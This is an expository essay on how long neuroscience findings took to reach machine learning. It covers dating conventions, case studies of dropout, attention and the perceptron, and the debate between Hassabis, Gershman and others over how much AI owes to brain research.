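# Time lags between neuroscience findings and their adoption in machine learning

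## Neurons, learning rules and the question of timing

In machine learning, programs learn from examples or trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. Several of its best-known methods resemble something neuroscientists had found in brains years earlier. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay on the shared history of the two fields, lists the usual examples: adjustable connections between units, the convolutional networks behind much of machine vision, reinforcement learning, and dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. How much neuroscience contributed to these methods is less settled. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, noted that people usually attribute the progress of those years to new statistical methods and faster computers, and argued that they often overlook ideas from neuroscience.

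The resemblances tend to appear late. Here, a lag is the number of years from the first publication of a finding about the brain to one of three later events: the first explicit computational model of it, the first machine-learning system to use it for a practical task, or the year it became standard in leading systems. Some lags lasted decades. Knowing roughly how a brain cell works, and how little of that an artificial network keeps, helps explain what had to pass from neuroscience to machine learning.

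### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals and sends them on. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* (Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues) divides a typical neuron into three parts. Branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons. The soma, or cell body, combines them. The axon, a long wire-like extension, carries the output away, sometimes over several centimetres.

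At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −65 millivolts relative to the outside. An incoming signal typically shifts that voltage by about 1 millivolt. If enough signals arrive close together to raise it 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels down the axon without changing shape. According to Gerstner and colleagues, a neuron needs about 20 to 50 incoming spikes to fire. All the spikes of a given neuron look alike, so they carry information in their number and timing rather than their shape.

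A synapse is the junction between two neurons. At the most common type, a spike makes the end of the axon release a chemical into a tiny gap. Receptors on the far side detect the chemical, ions flow into the receiving cell, and its voltage changes. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving cell more likely to fire, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, often connects to more than 10,000 others.

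The strength of a synapse can change with use, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity. According to Panuccio, Petrosini and Berretta (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity and the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory*, most neuroscientists regard it as the main cellular basis of learning. The form they have studied most is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after a period of activity. The first full reports of it, from experiments on rabbits, came out in 1973. Abraham, Bliss and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term potentiation*, recall that those reports were cautious because the experimenters had driven many nerve fibres at once with artificial pulses and could not tell whether a living animal ever used the effect. Evidence that animals do use it has since accumulated. Later experiments also found that the same pairing of signals can strengthen or weaken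 a synapse, depending on whether the sending or the receiving cell fires first.

Knowing that synapses change, and even which molecules change them, doesn't explain how billions of synapses each change in the direction that makes the whole animal better at something. Etter (2025) writes in *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, that the precise learning rule is still unknown.

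### Artificial networks and backpropagation

An artificial unit is a drastic simplification of a neuron. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used a version that is still recognisable in current systems. Unit $j$ takes the outputs $y_i$ of other units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results:

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i$$

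It then passes the total through a nonlinear function, in their case

$$y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The weight plays the part of synaptic strength, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, and the curve is a softened firing threshold. The spikes are gone, and a single number stands in their place. So is a division of labour that Etter points out: a biological neuron generally either excites or inhibits its targets, while an artificial unit can do both at once.

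A layer is a row of such units that take their inputs from the row below and pass their outputs to the row above. The nonlinearity matters because a stack of linear layers can do no more than one linear layer could. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden, and nobody specifies what their units should represent.

One task in the 1986 paper shows why hidden units are useful. The network receives six on-off inputs and must detect whether the pattern is symmetrical about its middle. No single input provides any evidence of symmetry, so connecting the inputs directly to the output fails. With two hidden units, the network learned a solution after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit ended up with weights of equal size and opposite sign on the two sides of the midpoint, so the inputs from a symmetrical pattern cancelled out.

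Training starts from small random weights and a measure of error. For one example with one output, Rumelhart and colleagues used $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-d)^2$, where $y$ is the actual output and $d$ the desired one. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$\Delta w = -\varepsilon\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

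The number $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. The derivative is hard to compute for a weight deep inside the network, because the weight's effect on the output passes through all the layers above it. Backpropagation, which several people worked out independently, efficiently computes the derivatives for all the weights.

A chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with two weights, is enough to show this. Omitting the nonlinearity keeps the arithmetic short.

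- **Forward pass.** The input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit's output is 1. The second weight is 3, so the final output is 3. The desired output is 5, and the error is ½ × (3 − 5)² = 2.
- **Backward pass.** The derivative of the error with respect to the output is 3 − 5 = −2. The second weight multiplies a hidden value of 1, so its own derivative is −2 × 1 = −2. To reach the hidden unit, the −2 travels back through the second weight and becomes −2 × 3 = −6. The first weight multiplies an input of 2, so its derivative is −6 × 2 = −12.
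- **Update.** With a step size of 0.01, the second weight rises to 3.02 and the first to 0.62. The output is now about 3.74 and the error has dropped from 2 to about 0.79.

With the nonlinearity restored, each backward step also multiplies by its slope at that unit. The same method applies to a network with billions of weights.

The step from −2 to −6 troubles neuroscientists because it uses the forward weight, 3, to send a signal in the reverse direction. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, and nobody has found a return path in the brain that holds exact copies of the forward strengths. Etter lists this among several objections; another is that backpropagation separates training from use, which brains don't seem to do. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded in 1986 that their procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains. The gap between backpropagation and the brain may be narrower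 than it looks, though. A variant called feedback alignment replaces the forward weights on the return path with fixed random numbers, and networks still learn surprisingly well on various tasks.

### Learning from reward

The procedure above requires a desired output for every example, but often there is none. Nobody can list the correct muscle commands for riding a bicycle, for instance. Reinforcement learning covers such cases. The program that learns, called the agent, observes its situation, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

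Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, illustrates this with a car that is in a valley and has too weak an engine to drive straight up to the goal at the top. The situation is the car's position and velocity, and the possible actions are forward thrust, reverse thrust and no thrust. The reward is −1 at every moment until the car reaches the goal. The car has to back up the opposite slope first and use the descent to gain speed.

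The individual rewards don't help the agent discover this, because each step gives a reward of −1 whatever the car does. The agent needs an estimate of value, the total reward it can expect from a given situation onwards. In this problem, value is the negative of the time left to reach the goal. A car high on the wrong slope may be further from the goal in metres than another car but closer in time, so its situation has the higher value. An agent that has learned good values can choose well by preferring actions that lead to high-value situations. If it also has a model that predicts the result of each action, it can plan before moving, which is called model-based reinforcement learning.

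### Three levels of copying

"Copying the brain" can mean different things, which we can distinguish using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr described in the 1970s. The top level is the problem the system has to solve. The middle level is the algorithm, which specifies the quantities the system represents and the steps it performs on them. The bottom level is the biological machinery that carries out those steps. In reward learning, the problem is to choose actions that lead to reward over time. One algorithm keeps a running estimate of value and corrects it after each surprise. The machinery is whatever cells and chemicals hold the estimate and deliver the correction.

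Engineers who borrow from the brain have mostly worked at the upper two levels. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) defend that choice in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* and treat biological detail as a guide that engineers may ignore where something else works better. Many facts about the brain will therefore never need a counterpart in software. For example, identifying the receptor that triggers long-term potentiation was a major discovery in neuroscience, but a programmer can implement an adjustable weight without knowing which receptor it is.

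Byrnes (2024), in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, part of a series on AI safety, uses aviation as a comparison and imagines someone in 1870 guessing what a flying machine would look like. "Kinda like birds" would have been a fair and partly correct guess. The Wright brothers studied large soaring birds closely, but they left out the flapping and added propellers like those on airships.

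### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can reason and act across the range of tasks that people and societies can handle, including science and technology. Definitions vary, and Byrnes declines to draw an exact line. His test case in Byrnes (2026), *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, is to write a business plan, found a company, and build it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, without any human intervention. He holds that today's AI falls far short of that.

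Brain-like AGI is AGI whose learning and decision algorithms resemble the brain's in their main principles, whether its designers took those principles from neuroscience or found them independently. The definition does not require spikes or dendrites, because the resemblance is at Marr's middle level, that of algorithms. It also leaves out brain parts that intelligence can do without. For example, some people born without a cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, hold jobs and live independently. Brain-like AGI differs from whole brain emulation, which would simulate a particular brain in detail.

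Byrnes sorts its ingredients by how common they already are in machine learning. All the popular methods have learning algorithms and representations spread over many units. Some have reinforcement learning, prediction of sensory input, or explicit planning. He thinks hardly any have human-like thoughts, which can combine an immediate action, a long-range forecast and a flexible plan within a single model of the world.

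Large language models acquire their abilities differently. Their training starts with predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, and Byrnes argues that this imitation accounts for most of what they can do. On his account, the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software, with a built-in reward function that makes pain bad, and food good when one is hungry. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to language models after the imitation stage, so the difference in the use of reinforcement learning is one of degree.

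Brains and standard networks also differ in two ways that do not depend on his theory. A brain keeps learning as long as it functions, whereas a standard network learns in a separate training phase. People also need far less data. The cognitive scientist Jay McClelland estimated in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024) that a language model needs about 100,000 times as much data as a person to learn a language.

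Not everyone thinks the gap is as wide as Byrnes does. A commenter on another of his essays, *Foom and Doom 1*, suggests that the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a language model, perhaps more efficiently, and that the missing piece in current AI is a counterpart to the structures beneath the cortex. If so, fewer findings remain to be made and carried over, and brain-like AGI might be a language model with additions.

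### The question of timing

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) describes the cortex as some 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, and says that dozens of theories about what those layers do all contradict one another. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI depends on principles of how the cortex works, its date depends on how long it takes to establish those principles and how long it then takes to build a working machine. The history of machine learning bears most directly on the second period. If past findings about the brain took decades to influence machine learning, should we expect the same of the findings that brain-like AGI would need?

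One simple answer is yes, because adoption of the earlier findings took a long time even though they were in public journals that any engineer could read. Neuroscientists have not yet made some of the findings that brain-like AGI needs, and adding a typical lag to an unknown future discovery date puts its arrival far off. Another reader of Byrnes's essay similarly argues that neuroscience is a fairly old field and still has not identified a core algorithm of intelligence, if there is one.

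The other simple answer is that the long lags only reflected slow computers. McClelland's account of backpropagation fits this answer: the procedure was in print in 1986, but it took about 25 years for Hinton and his students to use it to classify photographs impressively, on machines many orders of magnitude faster and with far more labelled images. Computing power is now much cheaper. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost 200,000 dollars in 2025, and expected the cost to fall to about 30,000 within five years. On this view, hardware is already fast enough to make use of a new finding about the brain, so the old lags tell us almost nothing about how long its adoption would take.

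## How to date a transfer from neuroscience and tell influence from resemblance

Both answers assume that the lags are long. But a lag means little unless we choose its end points in advance and have some reason to think the earlier event contributed to the later one. Popular histories of brain-inspired AI are often careless about both.

### Four dates

A lag starts at the finding date, the year a result about the brain first appeared in a form others could use. It can end at the model date (the first computational model), first working use (the first practical task) or wide adoption, so a single finding can have three different lags.

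Gershman (2024) reviews the history of convolutional networks in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in 1959, 1962 and 1965. Kunihiko Fukushima based a computational model on those papers in 1980. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the first practical network of this kind, on handwritten digits, in 1989. Convolutional networks became widely used after one won an image-recognition contest in 2012.

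| Later event | Lag from the 1959 paper | Lag from the 1965 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model (1980) | 21 years | 15 years |
| First working use (1989) | 30 years | 24 years |
| Wide adoption (2012) | 53 years | 47 years |

All six lags are calculated correctly, so a writer can make the transfer look quick or slow by choosing among them. Counting from the last paper to Fukushima's model gives 15 years, while the longest lag is 53. The definition of the finding date narrows the choice, but people can still disagree about which paper first contained what Fukushima needed.

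When an idea has not yet been widely adopted, only a minimum can be given for its lag. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 backpropagation paper, told an interviewer for Clark (2017), *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, that in 1973 he first thought about giving artificial networks a property of real synapses, which change in strength on several timescales. He built a small model at the time, and a major paper followed in 2016, a lag of 43 years counted from his model rather than from the date of a neuroscience finding. Yet in 2023, at MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, a discussion among AI researchers, he listed the same idea as an influence that had still not happened because suitable hardware was lacking.

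Medical researchers have met the same difficulty. People often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. That figure comes from Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, who estimated in 2000 that 14 per cent of original research comes to benefit patient care after that delay. They added up delays from separate studies of different stages, so nobody had followed one set of findings the whole way. In 2011, Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed the literature and found 23 papers that put numbers on such lags. Few were comparable, because they measured different things between different points.

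When an algorithm resembles something in the brain, it is still an open question whether it derives from neuroscience. This problem doesn't arise in medicine, where nobody doubts that a drug in a pharmacy descends from the trials that tested it.

### Influence, convergence and reverse flow

Influence means a documented case of a brain finding changing what a method's inventors did. Convergence means that engineers and evolution reached similar solutions independently. Reverse flow means that the algorithm came first and researchers later used it to explain brain data.

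The lag between a neuroscience finding and a machine learning method measures a transfer only if the finding influenced the method. If researchers developed the method independently, one can still calculate the gap between the two dates, but the method would have appeared when it did even if neuroscientists had made the finding 30 years earlier or not at all.

The evidence for influence varies in strength. Roughly from strongest to weakest, it can be:

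1. A statement by the inventors, at the time, that a particular finding led them to the method. Even this needs some care, since a biological motive makes a paper more attractive and authors can add one afterwards.
2. A citation of the finding in the paper that introduced the method. This shows that the inventors knew of the finding, though not that it changed what they did.
3. Shared people, such as an inventor who trained in neuroscience. They had the opportunity to borrow.
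4. A later recollection. Inventors remember things that nobody wrote down, but memory also drifts towards whichever story has become popular.
5. Mere likeness, which is what we would see under influence, convergence or reverse flow alike.

The order is a rule of thumb. A recollection with names and dates can be stronger evidence than a passing citation. The lack of any mention of neuroscience in a technical paper is weak evidence against influence, because such papers rarely include an account of how the idea arose.

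### Dropout

Dropout is a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely and then does badly on new ones. One cause is that hidden units come to depend on one another's quirks. During training, dropout multiplies the output $y_j$ of each hidden unit by a random switch $r_j$:

$$\tilde{y}_j = r_j\, y_j, \qquad r_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

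The usual choice for hidden units is $p = 0.5$, with a fresh draw for every training example. A unit therefore can't learn to depend on any other unit being present. After training, all the units stay on, and the programmer multiplies their outgoing weights by $p$ so that the next layer receives the same total input, on average, as during training. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ thinned networks that share weights, and the final network approximates an average over all of them.

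Dropout produced large gains in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012). On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network had been 160 errors. Dropout and a cap on the size of the weights reduced that to about 130, and randomly removing a fifth of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110. On photographs from 1,000 categories, dropout cut one network's error rate from 48.6 to 42.4 per cent, a record.

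Synapses do something similar to dropout, since a spike that reaches the end of an axon may fail to release any transmitter. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) mentions synapses so unreliable that only one message in ten gets through. *Quantal synaptic dilution enhances sparse encoding and dropout regularisation in deep networks* (2020) explicitly compares synapses with dropout. José del Castillo and Bernard Katz described the mechanism in 1954, in the nerves and muscles of frogs. Transmitter leaves in packets, and an impulse releases a random number of them, sometimes none. Dropout followed in 2012, 58 years later, so this seems to be another of the brain findings that took half a century or more to reach machine learning.

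Dropout does not exactly match synaptic failure. A failed synapse silences one connection, but dropout silences a whole unit and all its connections. *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* (2015) points out that a variant called DropConnect is a closer match. Synapses also keep failing throughout life, whereas dropout normally stops when training ends.

Random firing of whole neurons is a better fit, and reviewers have usually preferred it. Hassabis and colleagues state that such randomness motivated dropout and cite the 2012 paper for it. An essay from Stanford HAI also says that random neural activity inspired the technique. But the main text of the 2012 paper doesn't discuss noisy neurons or synapses, and its reference list has no study of the brain. It argues that dropout reduces co-adaptation between units and averages many networks with little computation.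 Its only biological comparison, at the end, is to sexual reproduction. According to a theory that Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Marcus Feldman published in 2008, sexual reproduction keeps breaking up large sets of genes that work well only together, which favours genes that are useful in many combinations.

In the 2012 paper this is only an "intriguing similarity". Two years later, *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) presented it as a motivation for the method, in a section titled "Motivation". The section also added a comparison with conspiracies, in which ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs all fifty people to play their parts. It doesn't mention biological neurons either.

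Hinton did talk about brains in 2012, but he proposed a transfer from machine learning to neuroscience. He titled a July lecture *A computational principle that explains sex, the brain, and sparse coding* (2012). The abstract of another talk, *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2012), presents random spiking as a biological puzzle that recent machine learning helps explain.

Hinton's later recollections complicate this account of dropout's origin. He gave the fullest one on Reddit in August 2016, in an answer that the Korean blog post *제프리 힌튼* (2016) reproduces. Around 2004, the statistician Radford Neal suggested to him that the brain might be big because it learns many models at once. Hinton thought this wasteful until he realised that each "model" could be a different subset of active neurons, which might also explain why random spiking helps. Soon afterwards he noticed that his bank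 kept moving its tellers around, and guessed that this made it harder for them to conspire. He tried the idea in 2004, "rather sloppily", found it no better than an existing method, and forgot about it. In 2011 he heard Papadimitriou lecture on sexual reproduction, recognised the same abstract idea, and returned to it with his students. At the 2023 panel he gave a much shorter version, in which dropout came from thinking about how neurons occasionally fail to spike when they should.

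The 2016 account is specific, and the 2012 paper thanks Neal for helpful discussions, so thinking about the brain probably had some part in dropout's origin. But Neal's contribution was a conjecture about why brains are large, and Hinton does not mention unreliable synapses in any of his accounts. *Continuous Dropout* (2019) still described a brain-based understanding of the method as something nobody had yet proposed.

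The 58-year lag should not count, because it rests only on resemblance. The record supports an interval of about eight years, from a careless trial in 2004 to a careful one in 2012, but that interval does not start with a neuroscience finding. The case for a lag from evolutionary biology is slightly better, at four years from the 2008 theory of sexual reproduction, although Hinton had already had the idea by then.

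Noisy neural transmission may have reached machine learning by another route. In 1990 Stephen Hanson published the stochastic delta rule, which gives each weight a mean and a spread, draws the actual weight at random, and adjusts both numbers during learning. On simple benchmark problems it found a solution more than 99 per cent of the time, while ordinary backpropagation with one hidden layer succeeded less than half the time. *Dropout is a special case of the stochastic delta rule* (2018), which Hanson co-wrote, gives noise in real neurons as part of the motive. That would make 1990 a model date, 36 years after del Castillo and Katz. But the 2012 dropout paper does not cite Hanson, and a mathematical relationship discovered afterwards cannot show that one method led to the other.

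### Attention in transformers

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind large language models. Its main component is called attention, and the name alone suggests a debt to psychology. The mechanism goes back to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier translation networks squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, and their output deteriorated as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and his co-authors kept a separate list $h_j$ for each source word and let the network form a new weighted average for each word $i$ of the translation:

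$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j$$

The network learns the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which add up to 1. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the score on a standard 100-point measure of translation quality rose from 17.8 to 26.8. They gave the bottleneck as their motive, and introduced the word "attention" later as an intuitive description of what the weights do.

Reviewers again credit neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues trace this translation system to studies of how the eye and brain select one part of a scene after another. That influence is plausible for image programs that take successive glimpses of a picture, but for translation the case rests mainly on resemblance. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2014 paper, did later endorse a link when he co-signed the article by Zador and colleagues, which calls attention-based networks "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain,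 though the examples cited there are about vision. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* describes the influence as one of spirit and warns that the implementations do not always follow the biology.

The stated motive for the translation system does not support measuring a 29-year lag from Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman's well-known 1985 model of shifting visual attention. Ellwood (2024), in *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention*, calls the connection between transformers and neuroscience tenuous, but proposes how real neurons could perform the transformer's comparisons through brief changes in synaptic strength. If experiments support his proposal, attention will become a case of reverse flow, from machine learning to neuroscience.

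### The dispute over what AI owes to neuroscience

Dropout and attention are small parts of a larger argument. Hassabis and colleagues hold that very few of the many possible designs for intelligence would work, so it makes sense to study the brain, the one working example. They expect this to provide new ideas, and reassurance about existing algorithms that are also found in the brain. Zador and 26 co-authors first called neuroscience "an important driver" of progress in AI, then "an essential driver" in the version published in 2023. The two papers are not independent, since Matthew Botvinick co-wrote both. But LeCun and Bengio, who co-wrote the second, have first-hand knowledge of some of the inventions.

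Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, disagrees. He argues that researchers cannot find principles just by looking at brain data, because they must already know what kind of structure to look for. That knowledge has usually come from other fields. For example, models of efficient coding in the senses came from information theory, and models of memory as a network settling into a stable state came from statistical physics. He concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

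His premise about data is persuasive, and people on the other side accept much of it. In his slides for *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton interprets the effect of firing order on synapses as a way of measuring how fast the receiving cell's activity is changing. In his theory, this rate of change carries the error signal for learning. The measurements alone would not have suggested that interpretation. "You need a computational theory to recognize what you discovered!", he wrote. Zador and colleagues also say the greatest challenge is deciding which biological details matter and which to ignore.

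This argument doesn't fully support Gershman's conclusion. Even if a theory has to come first, researchers can still use data to choose which of several theories to pursue. His examples from information theory and physics show what neuroscience imported, but they are little evidence of what AI imported. He relies on history for that, but examines only convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, two of the four cases he lists as standard. He grants that studies of vision and animal learning inspired them, but finds that the engineers departed from the data or had to solve the central problem themselves.

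He leaves out the earliest case, the artificial neuron, because he wants specific contributions that go beyond general ideas about neural computation. His opponents would count it as neuroscience's main contribution. Hinton said at the 2023 panel that it is not initially plausible that large networks of simple units could be powerful when they learn by changing the strengths of their connections, and that people explored the idea only because of neuroscience. Two cases out of four, with the case most favourable to his opponents excluded, cannot establish which way ideas "mostly" flowed.

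Gershman also objects that the word "inspiration" becomes meaningless if any loose resemblance counts. The objection applies to Demis Hassabis's remark at the same panel that neuroscience supplied a "soup of ideas" more than particular algorithms. Hassabis may well be right, but influence that diffuse cannot be dated. Requiring a documented path meets Gershman's objection by excluding such cases, though it also undercounts real influence.

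By 2023, the defenders of neuroscience's role in AI had come to doubt its future role more than its past one. Hinton said he had believed for 50 years that AI would work better if it were a bit more like the brain, but no longer really believed it. Hassabis still saw room for ideas about memory from neuroscience, but thought such inspiration had perhaps peaked.

Gershman proposes looking for convergence instead. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, that is a fairly good sign that the algorithm is on the right track. One of his examples is randomness in neural activity. Most of the proposed explanations for it come from engineering, including the idea that it prevents overfitting. His premise about theory also affects how to interpret the lags in cases of real influence. Part of the wait between a finding and its use may be the time it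 took someone to invent the theory that made the finding intelligible. If so, engineers could not have avoided that part of the wait by reading new findings sooner.

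## From model neurons and Hebbian plasticity to trained multilayer networks

Gershman left the artificial neuron out of his tally. It counts as two cases because a network of model neurons does nothing useful without a method for setting its connections, and that method has a different history from the model neuron.

### The all-or-none spike and the threshold unit

In 1914 the English physiologist Edgar Adrian published evidence that a nerve impulse is all or none. He weakened impulses by sending them through a stretch of nerve treated with alcohol, and found that they returned to full size in the healthy nerve beyond. The size of an impulse therefore depends on the nerve and not on the stimulus that started it.

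A cell with only two states behaves like a sentence that is either true or false. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, turned that observation into a theory of networks. Warren McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and Walter Pitts a young logician. They assumed that a neuron fires only if a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at about the same time, that one active inhibitory synapse is enough to prevent firing, and that the only delay worth counting is the one at the synapse. In modern notation, with inputs $x_i$ that are 0 or 1 and a threshold $\theta$:

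$$y(t+1) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i x_i(t) \ge \theta \text{ and no inhibitory input is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold in McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron had physiological support. They noted that nobody had seen an impulse at a single synapse make a neuron fire, but that several impulses arriving within a quarter of a millisecond could.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 2 and receives one synapse from each of two other neurons, A and B. Each active input adds 1 to the sum, so the neuron fires only when both are active, which means it computes AND. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes it compute OR. With the threshold still at 1, making the synapse from B inhibitory makes it compute "A and not B".

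McCulloch and Pitts used these pieces to reproduce an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly, but only cold if it stays there. In their network, the cell for "hot" fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. The cell for "cold" fires if the cold receptor was active in both of the last two steps.

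McCulloch and Pitts also proved that networks of their model neurons, without loops, can compute any logical expression that is false when all its inputs are silent. This includes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Anyone who followed the 1943 proof could have built a network for XOR, which later became famous as something neural networks supposedly could not compute.

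McCulloch and Pitts left learning out of their theory by assuming that a network's structure never changes. They knew that real nervous systems learn, and described learning as a lasting change that can survive sleep, convulsions and coma. For their purposes, they replaced any network that learns with a fixed one that behaves identically, but warned that this substitution did not explain learning.

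### Hebb's rule

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed an explanation in 1949, in *The Organization of Behavior*. If cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, he suggested, some growth or chemical change makes A more effective at firing B. He put this in words. Later writers condensed it into a formula for the change in a connection's weight $w$, where $x$ is the activity of the sending cell, $y$ the activity of the receiving cell, and $\eta$ a small number that sets the learning rate:

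$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y$$

Taken literally, the formula has a serious fault, because it lets weights grow without limit. A stronger connection produces more output, which strengthens the connection further, and if activities are never negative, the formula can never weaken it. For example, suppose a unit has one input, fixed at 1, and an output equal to its weight $w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each presentation adds $0.1w$ to the weight, multiplying it by 1.1. A weight that starts at 1 reaches about 117 after 50 presentations and nearly 14,000 after 100.

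Modellers therefore add a correction. In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja subtracted a term that grows with the square of the output:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(x\,y - y^2\,w)$$

In the example above, the weight now settles at 1, where the two terms cancel. With many inputs, Oja's unit learns without a teacher, and its weights come to pick out the direction in which the inputs vary most. Statisticians call this direction the first principal component and had been calculating it by other means since the beginning of the twentieth century.

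Hebb's theory also lacked a rule for inhibition. When Nathaniel Rochester and colleagues at IBM simulated the theory on a computer in 1956, the groups of cooperating cells that Hebb had predicted did not form properly until the team added inhibition.

Hebb's rule was still a theory when he published it in 1949, and he had no recordings of a synapse that strengthened as he described. Long-term potentiation, the main physiological support for the rule, was not published until 1973, 24 years after his book and seven years after Terje Lømo first noticed the effect in a rabbit. Direct tests of Hebb's condition that the receiving cell must be active as well as the sending one came in 1986. Anyone who built a machine with adjustable connections in the 1950s was therefore relying on what turned out to be a good guess about the brain.

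### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built such a machine. His paper *The Perceptron* (1958) describes a network with an artificial retina of on-off points, a middle set of "association units" that each receive connections from randomly chosen points, and a few response units that give the answer. The association and response units are threshold units much like the model neurons of 1943.

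The evidence that neuroscience influenced the perceptron is very strong. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and said that inventors of pattern-recognition machines were welcome to whatever they found useful. He described his model neuron as a direct descendant of McCulloch and Pitts's, and credited Hebb and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had also written on psychology, with shaping his general approach.

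Rosenblatt recalled that when he first proposed the perceptron, he mainly wanted a mechanism that would account for a finding by the psychologist Karl Lashley. Lashley had removed parts of rats' brains and reported in 1929 that memory loss depended more on how much cortex he removed than on which part. A memory spread over the strengths of many connections would behave this way.

The main learning rule in Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron paper was closer to Hebb's than to the error-driven rule that textbooks usually attribute to it. The experimenter forced the correct response, and the association units that were active at the time gained strength. Some versions already limited runaway growth. In the one that performed best, active units gained strength at the expense of inactive ones, which kept the total constant. Rosenblatt compared this to cells competing for nutrients. Reward and punishment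 appeared only in a variant near the end of the paper, in which active units could lose strength as well as gain it.

By 1962 Rosenblatt had made error correction one of his standard training procedures. Let the response unit give +1 if its weighted total is positive and −1 if the total is negative, and let $d$ be the desired response. The rule is then

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(d - y)\,x_i$$

Suppose three association units have weights of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6, and a pattern activates the first and the last. The total is 1.0, so the response is +1. The correct response is −1, so the error is −2. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight of each active connection changes by 0.3 × (−2) × 1 = −0.6, and the inactive one does not change. The new weights are −0.2, −0.1 and 0. The same pattern now gives a total of −0.2, so the response is −1, which is correct.

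Hebb's rule, applied to the same mistake at the same rate, would add 0.3 to each active connection, because input and output were both 1. The total would rise from 1.0 to 1.6, strengthening the wrong response. Forcing the correct output during training, as in 1958, avoids that problem, but the weights keep changing after the network has learned the answer. The error-driven rule stops changing them when the error reaches zero. To compute the error, it needs a desired response supplied from outside the network, which Hebb's rule does not include.

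If any set of weights classifies all the training patterns correctly, the new rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Novikoff gave a short proof in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* and credited the procedure to Rosenblatt. Roughly, each correction moves the weights at least a fixed distance in the direction of a solution, while their size can grow only slowly, so the corrections must eventually stop.

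The Mark I, a hardware perceptron with 512 association units, learned to identify eight block letters that appeared at random places on its retina. It also learned all 26 letters in fixed positions, which Rosenblatt considered about the limit of its capacity. When his team tried to teach it the alphabet in two typefaces at once, its accuracy never exceeded about 85 per cent. On tasks that hard, moving a letter was likely to stop the machine from recognizing it.

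### What one layer cannot do

The guarantee applies only if a solution exists, and no single threshold unit can compute XOR. Suppose the unit fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds $\theta$. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so $\theta$ cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each exceed $\theta$. Their sum then exceeds $2\theta$, which is at least $\theta$, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, which XOR does not allow.

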